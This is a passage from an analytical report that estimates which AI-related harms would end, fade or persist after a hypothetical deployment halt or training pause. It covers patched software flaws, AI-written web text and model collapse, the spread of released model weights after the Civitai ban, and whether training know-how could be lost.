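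VulnCheck's own count is lower, with only 217 fixes in total and 15 since early September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) attributes the difference to labelling, because 217 findings are marked "fixed" in the ledger but maintainers have released patches for 629. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) puts the number of patched flaws in early September at 421, so maintainers patched 208 flaws in the two months for which VulnCheck counts 15. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and Anthropic sells the model that finds them, so neither is neutral. The count of released patches is the better measure of removal because a patch works whether or not anyone has updated the label.

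Most of the backlog is also less dangerous than it first appears. Among flaws rated by both Anthropic's model Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high severity, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Attackers have so far exploited two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic.

Reports of flaws would keep arriving after a deployment halt. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November, and outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them. People do the reviewing, so they could keep confirming and reporting old findings for months after the last model stopped.

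A released patch protects only those who install it. In the year to October 2025, before the surge, organisations patched 26% of the flaws that the U.S. government lists as known to be exploited, down from 38% the year before, as CPO Magazine reports from an annual study by the telecoms company Verizon. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 to 43 days, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*.

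A deployment halt would slow some of the repair of software flaws. Anthropic says that Oracle now finds and fixes flaws several times faster, and that a recent Palo Alto Networks release had more than five times the usual number of patches. A halt would slow difficult repairs less. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, reports that two leading models seldom succeeded when asked to patch six serious and complex flaws. Their patches often closed only some of the routes an attacker could take, or changed how the program behaved.

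Attackers would also lose help. Google's researchers found that hackers increasingly use AI to work out which flaw a new patch fixes and attack systems that have not installed it. But attackers with downloaded models could carry on, while law-abiding maintainers would have to stop using hosted ones. A deployment halt that did not exempt security work could make the existing backlog more dangerous for the first year or two.

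### Classes after a deployment halt

| Harm | Class | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New fraud and abusive images from hosted models | Ends with the source | Strong that production stops; weak on how far total fraud would fall |
| Money already lost to fraud | Lasts until repaired | Strong where someone can pay a refund |
| Abusive images in private hands | Cannot be repaired | Strong, since nobody can trace every copy |
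| Distress at losing a chatbot | Fades without help for most people | Weak, because studies covered less than a month |
| Electricity use by AI | Ends with the source | Strong |
| Warming from past emissions | Lasts until repaired | Strong on the physics; nobody has tried repair at this scale |
| Emissions from leftover power plants | Lasts until repaired, where there is a net increase | Weak, because the plants may raise or lower emissions |
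| Known but unpatched software flaws | Fades without help | Moderate, from one company's counts over five months |

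## AI-written text on the web and in training data

After a deployment halt, AI-written pages would stay on the web until their owners took them down, and copies in archives and training data would last even longer.

### How much AI text is online

The best estimate of how much AI-written text is already on the web comes from the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web about once a month and supplies much of the text that developers train models on. They picked 10,000 English pages at random from each of 49 snapshots and ran them through a detector, a program that looks for wording typical of AI models. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published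 since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the share was 35%. Across all the pages sampled from 2026 snapshots, about 9% of those on .com sites showed these signs, compared with about 1% of those on .edu and .gov sites.

The 10% describes all pages, many of them old, while the 35% is closer to the share among new pages. Two other studies measured that share more directly. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled pages new to the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of the web, and classed about 35% of those from mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted. This matches Pew's figure partly by chance, because the samples differ. Only 10% to 15% of the pages in Pew's snapshots carry a publication date, and these are probably articles more often than shop listings or contact forms. Dolezal and colleagues judged each page by its longest paragraph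 and dropped pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words.

The highest figure comes from the marketing agency Graphite. Its report *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers only articles and listicles with a publication date, which publishers can most easily produce with a chatbot. Mostly AI-written pieces made up 36% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years. The share has stayed close to 50% since early 2025. Graphite suspects that publishers stopped increasing it because search engines rank such articles low. The total number of AI-written articles online keeps growing even though their share of new articles has levelled off.

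Detectors miss some AI-written text and flag some human writing. Researchers can measure how often they flag human writing by testing them on pages from before ChatGPT, where nearly every flag is a false alarm. Pew's detector flagged about 1% of those pages, and the three that Graphite used flagged between 1.4% and 1.8%. If Pew's rate still held in July 2026, people had written about one in eleven of the pages flagged then.

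Detectors also miss some AI writing, and this is harder to measure. Graphite's three detectors missed an average of less than 2% of the articles it had current models write for the test. But those articles were unedited, and many real ones mix human and machine work, as Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* points out.

The Pew Research Center also ran 62,370 pages through a second, commercial detector from the same company. The two detectors classified 96% of pages the same way, largely because most pages are easy to recognise as human-written. The published statistics imply that both detectors flagged only about half of the pages that at least one of them flagged. The overall share of pages flagged was still similar for both, since errors in opposite directions largely cancel out. Estimates for the whole web are therefore much more reliable than classifications of single pages.

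### How fast the share would fall

Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* reports that 38% of the pages in Common Crawl's 2013 snapshots were no longer online by October 2023. If they disappeared at a steady rate, the decay rate k is 0.048 a year and the half-life is 14.5 years.

If all AI writing stops, the snapshots stay the same size, and a new human-written page replaces each page that disappears, the AI share after t years is 10% × e^(−kt). The result depends heavily on which measured rate is used for k.

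| Measured rate of disappearance | Half-life | AI share after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38% gone after ten years (Pew) | 14.5 years | 7.9% | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| About a fifth gone after two years (Pew) | 6.2 years | 5.7% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Half gone after two years (dead pages only) | 2 years | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.01% |

Pew's two rates differ because pages disappear fastest when they are young. The last row comes from *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2024), which traced 27.3 million web addresses through the Internet Archive. Its two-year half-life was calculated only from pages that were already dead in 2023, so it is too short for pages in general. About 40% of the addresses first archived between 2012 and 2021 still worked in 2023, which fits a half-life of roughly four and a half years. That still implies faster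 loss than Pew's rates, partly because Garg and colleagues counted any page they could not reach as dead, while Pew counted only pages that returned error codes showing they were gone.

AI-written pages are all fairly new, so after a halt their share would probably fall quickly at first and then more slowly. A reasonable guess is 2% to 6% after ten years. The share could fall faster if owners stopped paying for sites that attract few readers. Once the share neared 1%, Pew's detector could no longer distinguish the remaining AI text from false alarms.

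The example also assumes that people keep writing new pages to replace the lost ones. If nobody did, human and AI pages would disappear at the same rate and the share would stay at 10%. Full replacement is an optimistic assumption, because contributions to Wikipedia and to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, have been falling.

The AI-written share of web pages would keep rising during a training pause. If 35% of new pages were still AI-written, the share would rise from 10% to between 15% and 21% in five years, depending on which of Pew's two rates applies. Recent growth has been faster. On .com sites, the share rose from 6.6% in the second half of 2025 to 9.4% in the 2026 samples.

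### Archives and copied errors

Web archives keep pages that would otherwise vanish. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* reports that its Wayback Machine, which shows old versions of web pages, holds about 72% of the 5.4 million addresses in Pew's study of disappearing pages. Of all the addresses in the study, 16% no longer work on the live web but are preserved in the Wayback Machine. Common Crawl also keeps its old snapshots, so the AI text in the July 2026 snapshot will still be there in 2046.

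In training data that combines all the snapshots, the AI share would therefore fall only as new human text was added. If an archive with 10% AI text grew each year by a twentieth of its original size, and people wrote all the new pages, the share would take twenty years to drop to 5%.

Errors can last even longer when people or models copy them. "Vegetative electron microscopy" sounds like a laboratory technique but is meaningless. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the phrase to two articles from the 1950s. Digitisation software had read straight across two columns and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron" in the other. The phrase reappeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably through a translation error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

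Snoswell and colleagues then gave language models passages from the original articles to complete. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently completed them with the nonsense phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in the later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers compared what they knew of each model's training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source.

By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase. AI cannot be responsible for all of them, because some are older than chatbots. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that a Russian chemist flagged the phrase on a public forum in November 2022. The publisher Elsevier at first defended the phrase's use in one paper but later issued a correction.

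Twenty-two papers are a tiny share of the scientific literature, and this error was easy to find because the phrase is meaningless. A plausible wrong number would be much harder to notice. Removing a known error is also difficult, because a filter that deleted every text containing the phrase would also delete the articles that explain the mistake.

Copying slows the decline of AI-written text. If a fraction k of the copies is removed each year and new ones are made at a rate c, the stock shrinks at a rate of k − c. With 5% of copies disappearing each year, the half-life is 14 years. If copying also adds three new ones a year for every hundred that exist, the half-life is 35 years. A deployment halt would stop hosted models from making copies, but not people who cite papers without reading them closely.

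### Model collapse

AI text can also harm models trained on it. Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety in models trained repeatedly on the output of other models. It can begin when rare terms drop out by chance. Suppose a term makes up one in 10,000 words of human writing, and a model that reproduces this frequency exactly writes a corpus of 10,000 words. There is a 37% chance that the term never appears, in which case a second model trained only on that corpus would never produce it. If the term does appear, it may still drop out of the next corpus. After five generations, the chance that it has gone is 73%.

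Each generation of models keeps common words and loses rarer ones, so it covers a narrower range than the one before. It also learns the previous generation's errors as if they were facts.

Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in language models in a 2024 *Nature* paper. According to *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), the models at first underrepresent rare patterns while their average performance looks stable. Then their output becomes less varied and less accurate, and in extreme cases they produce nonsense.

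Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that new text on the real web joins the old text instead of replacing it. They compared the two cases using linear regression, a simple statistical model. When each generation's data replaced the previous generation's, the error after n generations was n times its original size. When the data accumulated, the error was 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² times its original size, which stays below 1.65. The nth batch makes up only 1/n of the accumulated data, so the errors in later batches have less effect. Ott similarly found that other simple models collapse unless the data grow fast enough or earlier data remain in use.

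*Strong Model Collapse*, a later theoretical paper by Dohmatob and colleagues, was less reassuring. It found that training data can harm a model even if only one part in a thousand is synthetic. The paper used "collapse" in a different sense, to mean that adding more data stops improving the model. A larger corpus averages out random errors but does not remove a consistent difference between AI and human writing. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a model's error can stay within a fixed limit and still be larger than it would have been with human text alone.

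Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, tested different shares of AI-written training text on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. In each generation, Wang further trained a fresh copy of GPT-2 on 2,000 text samples, some written by the previous generation's model and the rest from human-written Wikipedia articles. Wang measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

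| Share of AI text in each generation | Perplexity after seven generations |
|---|---|
| 0% | 33.5 |
| 25% | 34.4 |
| 50% | 35.9 |
| 75% | 38.6 |
| 100% | 126.9 |

Most of the loss came from the last quarter. When half the text was human, perplexity rose by 1.9 in the first generation and by only about 0.6 more over the next six. With no human text, perplexity kept climbing, and the share of distinct word pairs in the output fell from 0.68 to 0.38. Using AI text from five models instead of one reduced the damage slightly when all the text was synthetic and made no detectable difference when half of it was. The models were small and the training runs short, but the share of AI text on the web, 10%, is also far below the shares at which these models broke down.

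### Contamination, cleaning and recontamination

Wang also built a mathematical model of how contamination passes between corpora and AI models, borrowed from the study of epidemics. Contaminated models add AI text to corpora, and contaminated corpora spoil the models that developers train on them. Filtering can clean a corpus and retraining can replace a model, but either can become contaminated again. Whether contamination spreads or dies out depends on

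R₀ = √( β_D β_M / [(γ_D + μ_D)(γ_M + μ_M)] )

| Symbol | Meaning | Wang's baseline, per month |
|---|---|---|
| β_D | Rate at which models contaminate corpora | 0.216 |
| β_M | Rate at which corpora contaminate models | 0.340 |
| γ_D | Rate at which people clean corpora | 0.099 |
| γ_M | Rate at which developers retrain models on clean data | 0.060 |
| μ_D, μ_M | Rates at which corpora and models go out of use | 0.02, 0.03 |

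Contamination dies out if R₀ is below 1. With the baseline values it is 2.62, so contamination persists and returns after any single clean-up.

By this formula, a halt that only cut AI writing would have to lower β_D by more than 85% to bring R₀ below 1. If private copies of open-weight models kept AI writing at a fifth of its pre-halt rate, R₀ would be 1.17 and contamination would persist at a lower level. If AI writing stopped completely, the number of contaminated corpora would halve in about six months. If the halt also covered AI detectors such as Pew's, cleaning could stop too, and halving would then take almost three years.

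All these results depend on rates that Wang estimated from scattered public data and describes as illustrative. Wang's model also treats a corpus as either contaminated or clean, so it doesn't estimate how much worse a model trained on a contaminated corpus would be.

Researchers know little about how much cleaning training data helps, as one filtering experiment illustrates. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) hid eight invented facts in a small collection of documents, 70% of it contaminated. They scored the documents for signs of AI writing, removed the worst ones in stages, and tested how many of the facts a small model could recall after training on the rest. With nothing removed, the model already recalled all eight facts when the contamination was repetitive handwritten filler and seven when it was real AI text, so filtering could hardly improve the result.

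This does not show that contamination is harmless. Myakala and colleagues attribute this result to their design, in which the model saw each fact so often that it memorised it regardless of the surrounding text. Filtering too much did reduce recall. When they removed 75% of the documents, recall fell to six facts and five, because the filter had started deleting documents that contained the facts.

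Commercial models kept improving through 2026 while the share of web text written by AI rose. Contamination has therefore not stopped progress, though models might have improved faster on cleaner text. Developers can filter their training data and reuse older snapshots of the web. Dolezal and colleagues add that contamination is unlikely to harm later rounds of training, because these mostly use new data made for the purpose.

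### Readers, future models and the historical record

Readers see much less AI text than publishers produce. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* found that people had written 86% of the articles on the first two pages of Google results in June 2025, and 93% of the articles ranked first. Graphite sells advice on appearing in search results, but this finding gives its customers little reason to order AI articles.

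Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written web pages were, by one measure, 33% more similar to one another in meaning than human-written pages were. The AI pages were also much more positive in tone. The researchers had people check factual claims from the sampled pages and found no significant rise in errors as the share of AI pages grew, although three-quarters of the Americans they surveyed believed they were encountering more errors. The study could have missed a small rise because it had only 50 fact-checkers for 33 months of pages.

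AI search tools might make this uniformity worse. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) describes simulations by Graphite in which models answered questions using pages built from earlier AI answers, and their recommendations grew more alike. Nobody has shown this happening in real use. A deployment halt would switch off these tools, and ordinary search would bring in new human-written pages long before all the AI pages disappeared. Most of the harm to readers would probably fade within a few years.

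The problem for future models would last longer, because snapshots that already contain AI-written text would stay contaminated, but developers have a good way to repair it. Common Crawl's snapshots go back to 2008, and the Internet Archive has saved more than a trillion pages. Humans wrote almost all of the text stored there before November 2022. Developers can train on this text directly, mix it with newer material, or, as Myakala and colleagues do, use it as a reference for uncontaminated writing.

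The stored text contains nothing about events since 2022, so a model trained on it alone would be increasingly out of date. It also contains older mistakes, including the misread columns that produced "vegetative electron microscopy". To cover recent events, developers need new writing from people they have reason to trust, which costs more than collecting whatever is online.

Nobody can now establish who wrote many of the web pages published since ChatGPT appeared, which is a problem for historians. Someone studying the public opinion of 2025 will find product reviews, blog posts and comments that may not express any person's view. Detectors can estimate how much of a large collection is AI-written, but they can't determine who wrote one short text. Researchers might be able to identify some AI-written pages from AI companies' logs, if the companies kept the logs and let researchers search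 them.

Efforts to keep human writing away from AI companies have also damaged the web's historical record. In August 2025, the programmer Simon Willison reported on his weblog that Reddit had said it would block the Wayback Machine from saving its posts, comments and user profiles, because AI companies had been collecting them from there. Reddit could lift the block after a halt, but the Wayback Machine could not recover posts deleted in the meantime.

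| Harm, after a deployment halt | Class | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More uniform reading matter | Fades without help | Moderate on the uniformity; weak on how fast it would fade |
| Lower quality of future models | Lasts until repaired | Strong for small models trained only on AI text; weak for real training data |
| Copied errors in scientific papers | Lasts until repaired | Strong for one traced phrase; weak on how many others exist |
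| Unknown authorship of pages since late 2022 | Cannot be repaired for most pages | Moderate, because company logs could identify some |
| Human posts deleted before any archive saved them | Cannot be repaired | Strong that they are lost; weak on how many |

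## Released model weights and published methods

AI-written pages disappear from the web when their owners stop paying for them, but a halt would not remove the copies of released model weights that thousands of people may hold. People could still do less harm with these weights if they could get fewer chips or faced stronger defences.

### Why nobody can recall a download

Someone who has downloaded a model needs a program to run it, and several good ones are free. Neither the file nor the program has to contact the developer, so the developer can't switch a copy off and usually doesn't know who has one. The provider of a hosted model, by contrast, can correct a fault for all users at once.

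The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the release of weights irreversible. Developers can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model, but they can't make anyone install it. Similarly, court orders to delete a model reach only the copies that the company controls.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them afterwards. If it learns after release that the model is too dangerous, it can only turn to wider measures, such as better defences across society. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend deciding in stages before release. The Chinese company Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, did this with GLM-5.3. It first let selected security partners test the model, then widened access, and published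 the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

Closed weights could also be stolen, and a stolen file would be as hard to recall as a published one. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

Most people look for models on a few large hosting sites, above all Hugging Face. According to Bengio and colleagues, taking a model down there is a significant barrier to many casual users, though determined ones can find a copy elsewhere.

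How much it helps to remove released model weights depends on who does the harm. Deleting the copies that are easiest to find could prevent much of the harm done by thousands of casual users, such as teenagers who make sexual images of their classmates. An attack on a power grid might take only one capable group with one copy, so deleting 99% of the copies would hardly reduce that danger.

### The Civitai ban

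Civitai opened in November 2022 as a site for sharing image-generating models and smaller files that adapt them to a particular style or person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) counted 34,439 models there with the tag "Celebrity" by the end of 2024. People had downloaded them 14.9 million times. Including a small number on Hugging Face, the paper found almost 35,000 models made to imitate real people.

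The researchers examined about 2,000 of these models more closely, and 96% of them imitated women. Not all the people imitated were famous, and one with the "Celebrity" tag had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Civitai forbade sexual images of real people on its pages but did not clearly forbid the models that could produce them. A few people supplied a large share of the models. One user had uploaded 975, while half of the 2,804 uploaders had contributed just one.

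Under pressure from card payment processors, Civitai changed its rules several times in 2025. It tightened its general content rules on 23 April. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) found from upload dates that people copied a large number of harmful models from Civitai to an archive site the next day. Of the harmful models that reached the archive in April, 79% arrived that day. The stricter rules barely slowed production, with Civitai gaining 451 new harmful models in April and 446 in May.

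In May, Civitai banned all models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited the payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe. Users had begun organising an archive on the chat service Discord earlier that month. Civitai gave uploaders a short period before removing their models, which also gave the archivists time to copy them.

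Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* used their list to trace more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face. The uploaders had given the files uninformative names, so a moderator could not tell from the page what they were. About a tenth of the deleted models were back on a major public site, and the true share was probably higher because hundreds of people were still finding and uploading more.

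Two later studies started with models that were still available and looked back at their history, so their percentages are not survival rates. Wang and colleagues found that 12% of the 8,318 harmful models in the archive had disappeared from the site they came from. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) found that 63% of the sexual models that users of the message board 4chan shared through one archive had been deleted by their hosts at least once. To measure what removal achieves, a study has to start with the deleted models and count how many survive, as 404 Media did.

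The ban did make such models harder to host. A second site, Tensor.Art, also restricted them, and 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that their makers were running out of easy ways to host them. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found a brief rise in the sharing of such tools on 4chan in July and August 2025, which may have been traffic that the ban displaced.

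In 41 days in early 2026, Cui and colleagues collected 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos of real people from a single 4chan board, or nearly 600 a day. Nobody had made the same count before the ban, so it is unknown whether the ban reduced the number of abusive images. More than half of the items collected showed people who were not celebrities, and newer tools need only one photograph of the victim. Deleting models of particular people therefore addresses a shrinking part of the problem. The general tools remain easy to get. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that a European watchdog found seven of the nine top image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain request.

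### Copies of copies

Language models spread in a similar way. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had removed the safeguards, published between January 2024 and March 2026. Other users had repackaged them into 8,164 compressed versions, an average of 2.4 per original, but one producer's 192 models led to about 1,800 repackaged versions, more than nine each.

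Extra copies make removal less effective. If moderators have a 90% chance of finding and deleting each copy of a model, a model with one copy has a 10% chance of remaining available. With three copies the chance is 27%, and with ten it is 65%.

This calculation assumes that moderators find each copy independently, but a few people make most of the copies. Hugging Face could remove 52% of the repackaged versions by closing the three accounts that produced them. One of the three, with 11% of the total, had disappeared from the site by the time 10a Labs published its results. Wang and colleagues likewise traced thousands of archived image-model files to only 424 accounts. The public supply is therefore easier to disrupt than the number of copies suggests, although closing an account doesn't remove the files that people have already downloaded.

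Hugging Face has seldom used this power against language models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company hosted more than 6,500 language models with labels showing that someone had removed their safeguards. By November it had taken down one model marketed for cyberattacks and left many others in place. The available figures therefore mostly reflect what happens when a host does little, and one that tried harder might do better.

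Even a model's own developer may be unable to withdraw it from circulation. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) describes Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, as particularly implicated in producing child sexual abuse images. Runway, which created the model, took down the model's Hugging Face page in 2024. Comfy-Org now offers an identical file on its *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page and says it preserves the file for purposes such as testing old models.

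Hugging Face's download records suggest that the withdrawal had little effect. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) ranks the models that first appeared on the site between August 2024 and August 2025. An entry named after Stable Diffusion 1.5 came second, with 2.4% of downloads, and another with "archive" in its name had 1.1%. Both appear to be new uploads of the withdrawn model. Most people who downloaded them probably had harmless purposes, but anyone with a harmful one could get the file just as easily.

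### Chips and the size of the model

A model file is useless without chips to run it, and chips wear out. In 2024 Meta reported that faults in chips or their memory had interrupted the training of its Llama 3 model 220 times in 54 days, on a system of 16,384 Nvidia chips. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would fail each year, and half would fail within about seven and a half years. This is a rough estimate, because technicians can return some faulty chips to service and lightly used chips may last longer.

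At a constant failure rate, about a sixth of the chips would still work after twenty years if nobody replaced the ones that failed. But few proposals for a halt would stop chip production altogether. People would keep buying new computers for games, films and office work, and old AI models would run on those too.

Model size is a tighter limit. Cui and colleagues note that SDXL, a later member of the Stable Diffusion family, needs a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, which many home computers have. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes, so holding it in memory takes thirteen data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each.

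Few people own that much equipment, so most users of the largest open models would have to rent it. A deployment halt could affect these users by forbidding cloud companies to run such models for customers. But many of the language models without safeguards are small. Of the entries 10a Labs counted, 41% had between three and eight billion weights, few enough to run on a good laptop.

### Whether old models stay dangerous

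Longpre and colleagues observe that a better or more efficient version of a model usually appears well within a year. Most downloads of pre-2023 models come from automated software that never really uses them. If misuse followed the same pattern, the harm from each released model would fade quickly.

The harm from abusive images has not faded as the models that make them have aged. Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector that attributed about 42% of the fully synthetic images in their collection to the Stable Diffusion family, whose most popular members date from 2022 and 2023. The detector can be wrong about single images, but such a large share is unlikely to be a mistake. A fake nude picture is just as humiliating when a newer model could have made a sharper one, and the victim has no defence that improves with time.

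Cyberattacks are different because attackers compete with defenders. A given model can find only some of the flaws in a given program. Once maintainers have fixed those flaws and users have installed the patches, the model is of little use against that program. The danger would therefore decline after a halt, perhaps over several years, given how slowly maintainers have been working through the flaws Anthropic reported to them. It would not fall to zero, because new software brings new flaws and some organisations never install patches.

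Defences outside AI models can limit other dangers. If a released model could help someone design a dangerous virus, it could still do so after a halt. The person would still have to obtain the DNA, though, and companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. Bengio and colleagues list DNA screening, vaccine stockpiles and offline computer backups among many ways to make society more resilient, but they found little concrete evidence of how well such measures work against AI-related harm.

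### What a training pause does to the gap

Defenders' main advantage is that the best closed models are ahead of the best open ones. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year. It had narrowed since January 2025, as the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba released stronger open-weight models.

While development continues, this gap gives defenders a head start. A company that uses the best closed model to search its own software for vulnerabilities has less than a year before attackers can download an equally good model. This cycle repeats with each new closed model.

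If a training pause covered everyone, the best closed models would keep their lead over open models for as long as it lasted. Defenders could spend years using those closed models to find and fix the flaws that attackers could exploit with a fixed set of open models. But defenders would get no newer models, and the released models would stay close to the best available throughout the pause.

The lead would also disappear if companies published weights they had trained before the pause, which is a reason to combine a training pause with a ban on releasing weights. A pause that bound only companies with closed models would be worse for defenders, because developers of open-weight models would match the paused models in less than a year if they kept up their pace.

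### What papers and code preserve

If someone deleted every copy of a model, people could still train it again from published methods. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in a 2017 paper, and copies of the paper are everywhere. Training an old model again also gets cheaper over time. In July 2024 the programmer Andrej Karpathy reported that he had reproduced the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, in 24 hours on eight rented chips for $672.

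Deleting a leading model would achieve more, because developing one costs hundreds of millions of dollars and the published instructions are incomplete. Companies rarely describe exactly which texts they trained on and in what proportions. Even open-weight developers have become more secretive. According to Longpre and colleagues, models that disclosed their training data accounted for 79% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. The unpublished details are in company files and in the experience of the people who did the work.

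### Could people forget how to train AI?

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that a technology can be uninvented. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down, from tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and pass on in person. American weapons designers told them that making a bomb took judgement as well as explicit knowledge, because the designers' computer programs simplified the physics and only experience taught them when to trust the results. The ability to make a bomb could therefore be lost even if the documents survived.

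MacKenzie and Spinardi also compared how long countries took to develop their first atomic bombs. The Los Alamos laboratory opened in spring 1943 and tested a bomb in July 1945. Spies gave Soviet scientists a detailed description of that bomb in 1945, but the Soviets did not test their copy until August 1949. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos and still took from January 1947 to October 1952 to develop and test its own bomb. Much of the time went into producing plutonium, so this is weaker evidence than it first appears.

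Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi concluded in 1995 that if design work stopped and no new generation learned it, nuclear weapons would, in a qualified sense, have been uninvented. Anyone who wanted them later would have to reinvent part of the process, which is slower and less certain than copying.

A later case supports them. When the United States needed more of a secret warhead material called Fogbank in the 2000s, its weapons agency no longer knew how to make it. The U.S. Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the agency had kept few records from the 1980s and that almost all the expert staff had left. The agency eventually relearned the process, at considerable cost. An experiment from the 1960s suggests the opposite. The Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design, but not build, a bomb using public sources. Within three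 years they had a design that experts considered workable.

Part of the argument applies to AI. Training a very large model takes practical skill, much of it in keeping thousands of chips working together. Meta's engineers had to restart the training of one language model by hand at least 35 times in two months because of hardware failures. Making the chips takes even more skill. In 2023 the manufacturer TSMC postponed production at its first factory in Arizona because it lacked specialist workers, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help. If such work stopped for a generation, it would probably be hard to resume.

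Existing models would remain usable even if people lost the ability to train new ones. Someone who has a model's weights can copy and run them without knowing how the model was trained. Bombs can't be copied this way, so a country that wants more of them needs people who know how to make them.

Even that ability would be hard to lose, because the know-how is spread across many companies and countries, and rivals quickly work out what they have not been told. DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model from China, matched OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released a first version of o1. DeepSeek's researchers were already experienced, however, so their speed is little evidence of how quickly people could catch up if they had to start again after everyone with experience had retired.

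A training pause would also leave much of the skill in use. People would keep training models below the threshold and would lose practice only in the skills specific to the largest runs. Engineers have written down some of those skills too, for example in the log Meta published of the training run with the 35 restarts. A language model that can write and debug training code also makes some of this expertise available to people who never acquired it, a possibility MacKenzie and Spinardi had no reason to consider in 1995.

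Developers would take decades to forget how to train powerful models. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, but it still has the weapons and people who can design them. During a pause of a few years, developers would lose some practice, but the ideas and chips that built up in the meantime would tend to speed up progress afterwards. A halt long enough to erase the skill of training powerful models would also erase much of the skill of testing and controlling them, since the same people have both.

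| Harm or danger, after a halt | Class | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Easy public access to harmful models | Lasts until repaired, by removal from the main hosts | Moderate, mainly from one large ban |
| Access for determined users | Cannot be repaired | Strong, since nobody can trace every copy |
| New abusive images from downloaded models | Lasts until repaired, and then only in part | Strong that old models remain in use; weak on what would reduce the harm |
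| Cyberattacks with models already released | Fades without help where people keep fixing software | Weak, because nobody has measured it |
| Misuse of published methods | Cannot be repaired | Strong that the methods remain; weak on how much they help without unwritten know-how |
| Ability to train dangerous new models | Cannot be repaired, though it might weaken over decades without practice | Weak, mostly by analogy with nuclear weapons |

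## Skills people lose or never learn

Doctors and students, like developers, need practice to build and keep their skills. A doctor who lets an AI system look for growths and a student who has a chatbot do the algebra both practise less than before. A deployment halt would leave them to work unaided. The doctor would have to refresh a skill she built up over decades, while the student might have to learn algebra for the first time.

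Most experiments on AI and skill compare people who worked with AI with people who did the same tasks alone, and then test everyone without it. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, points out that a lower score in the AI group does not show that anyone became worse than they were at the start. Both groups may have improved, the AI group by less. Predicting what would happen after a halt also requires testing the same people again weeks or months later, which few researchers have done.

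### Tests straight after using AI

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with American adults. In one, about half the participants answered five reading comprehension questions with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the rest answered them alone. Everyone then answered three more questions without the assistant. The average solve rate was 0.76 for those who had started with the assistant and 0.89 for the others.

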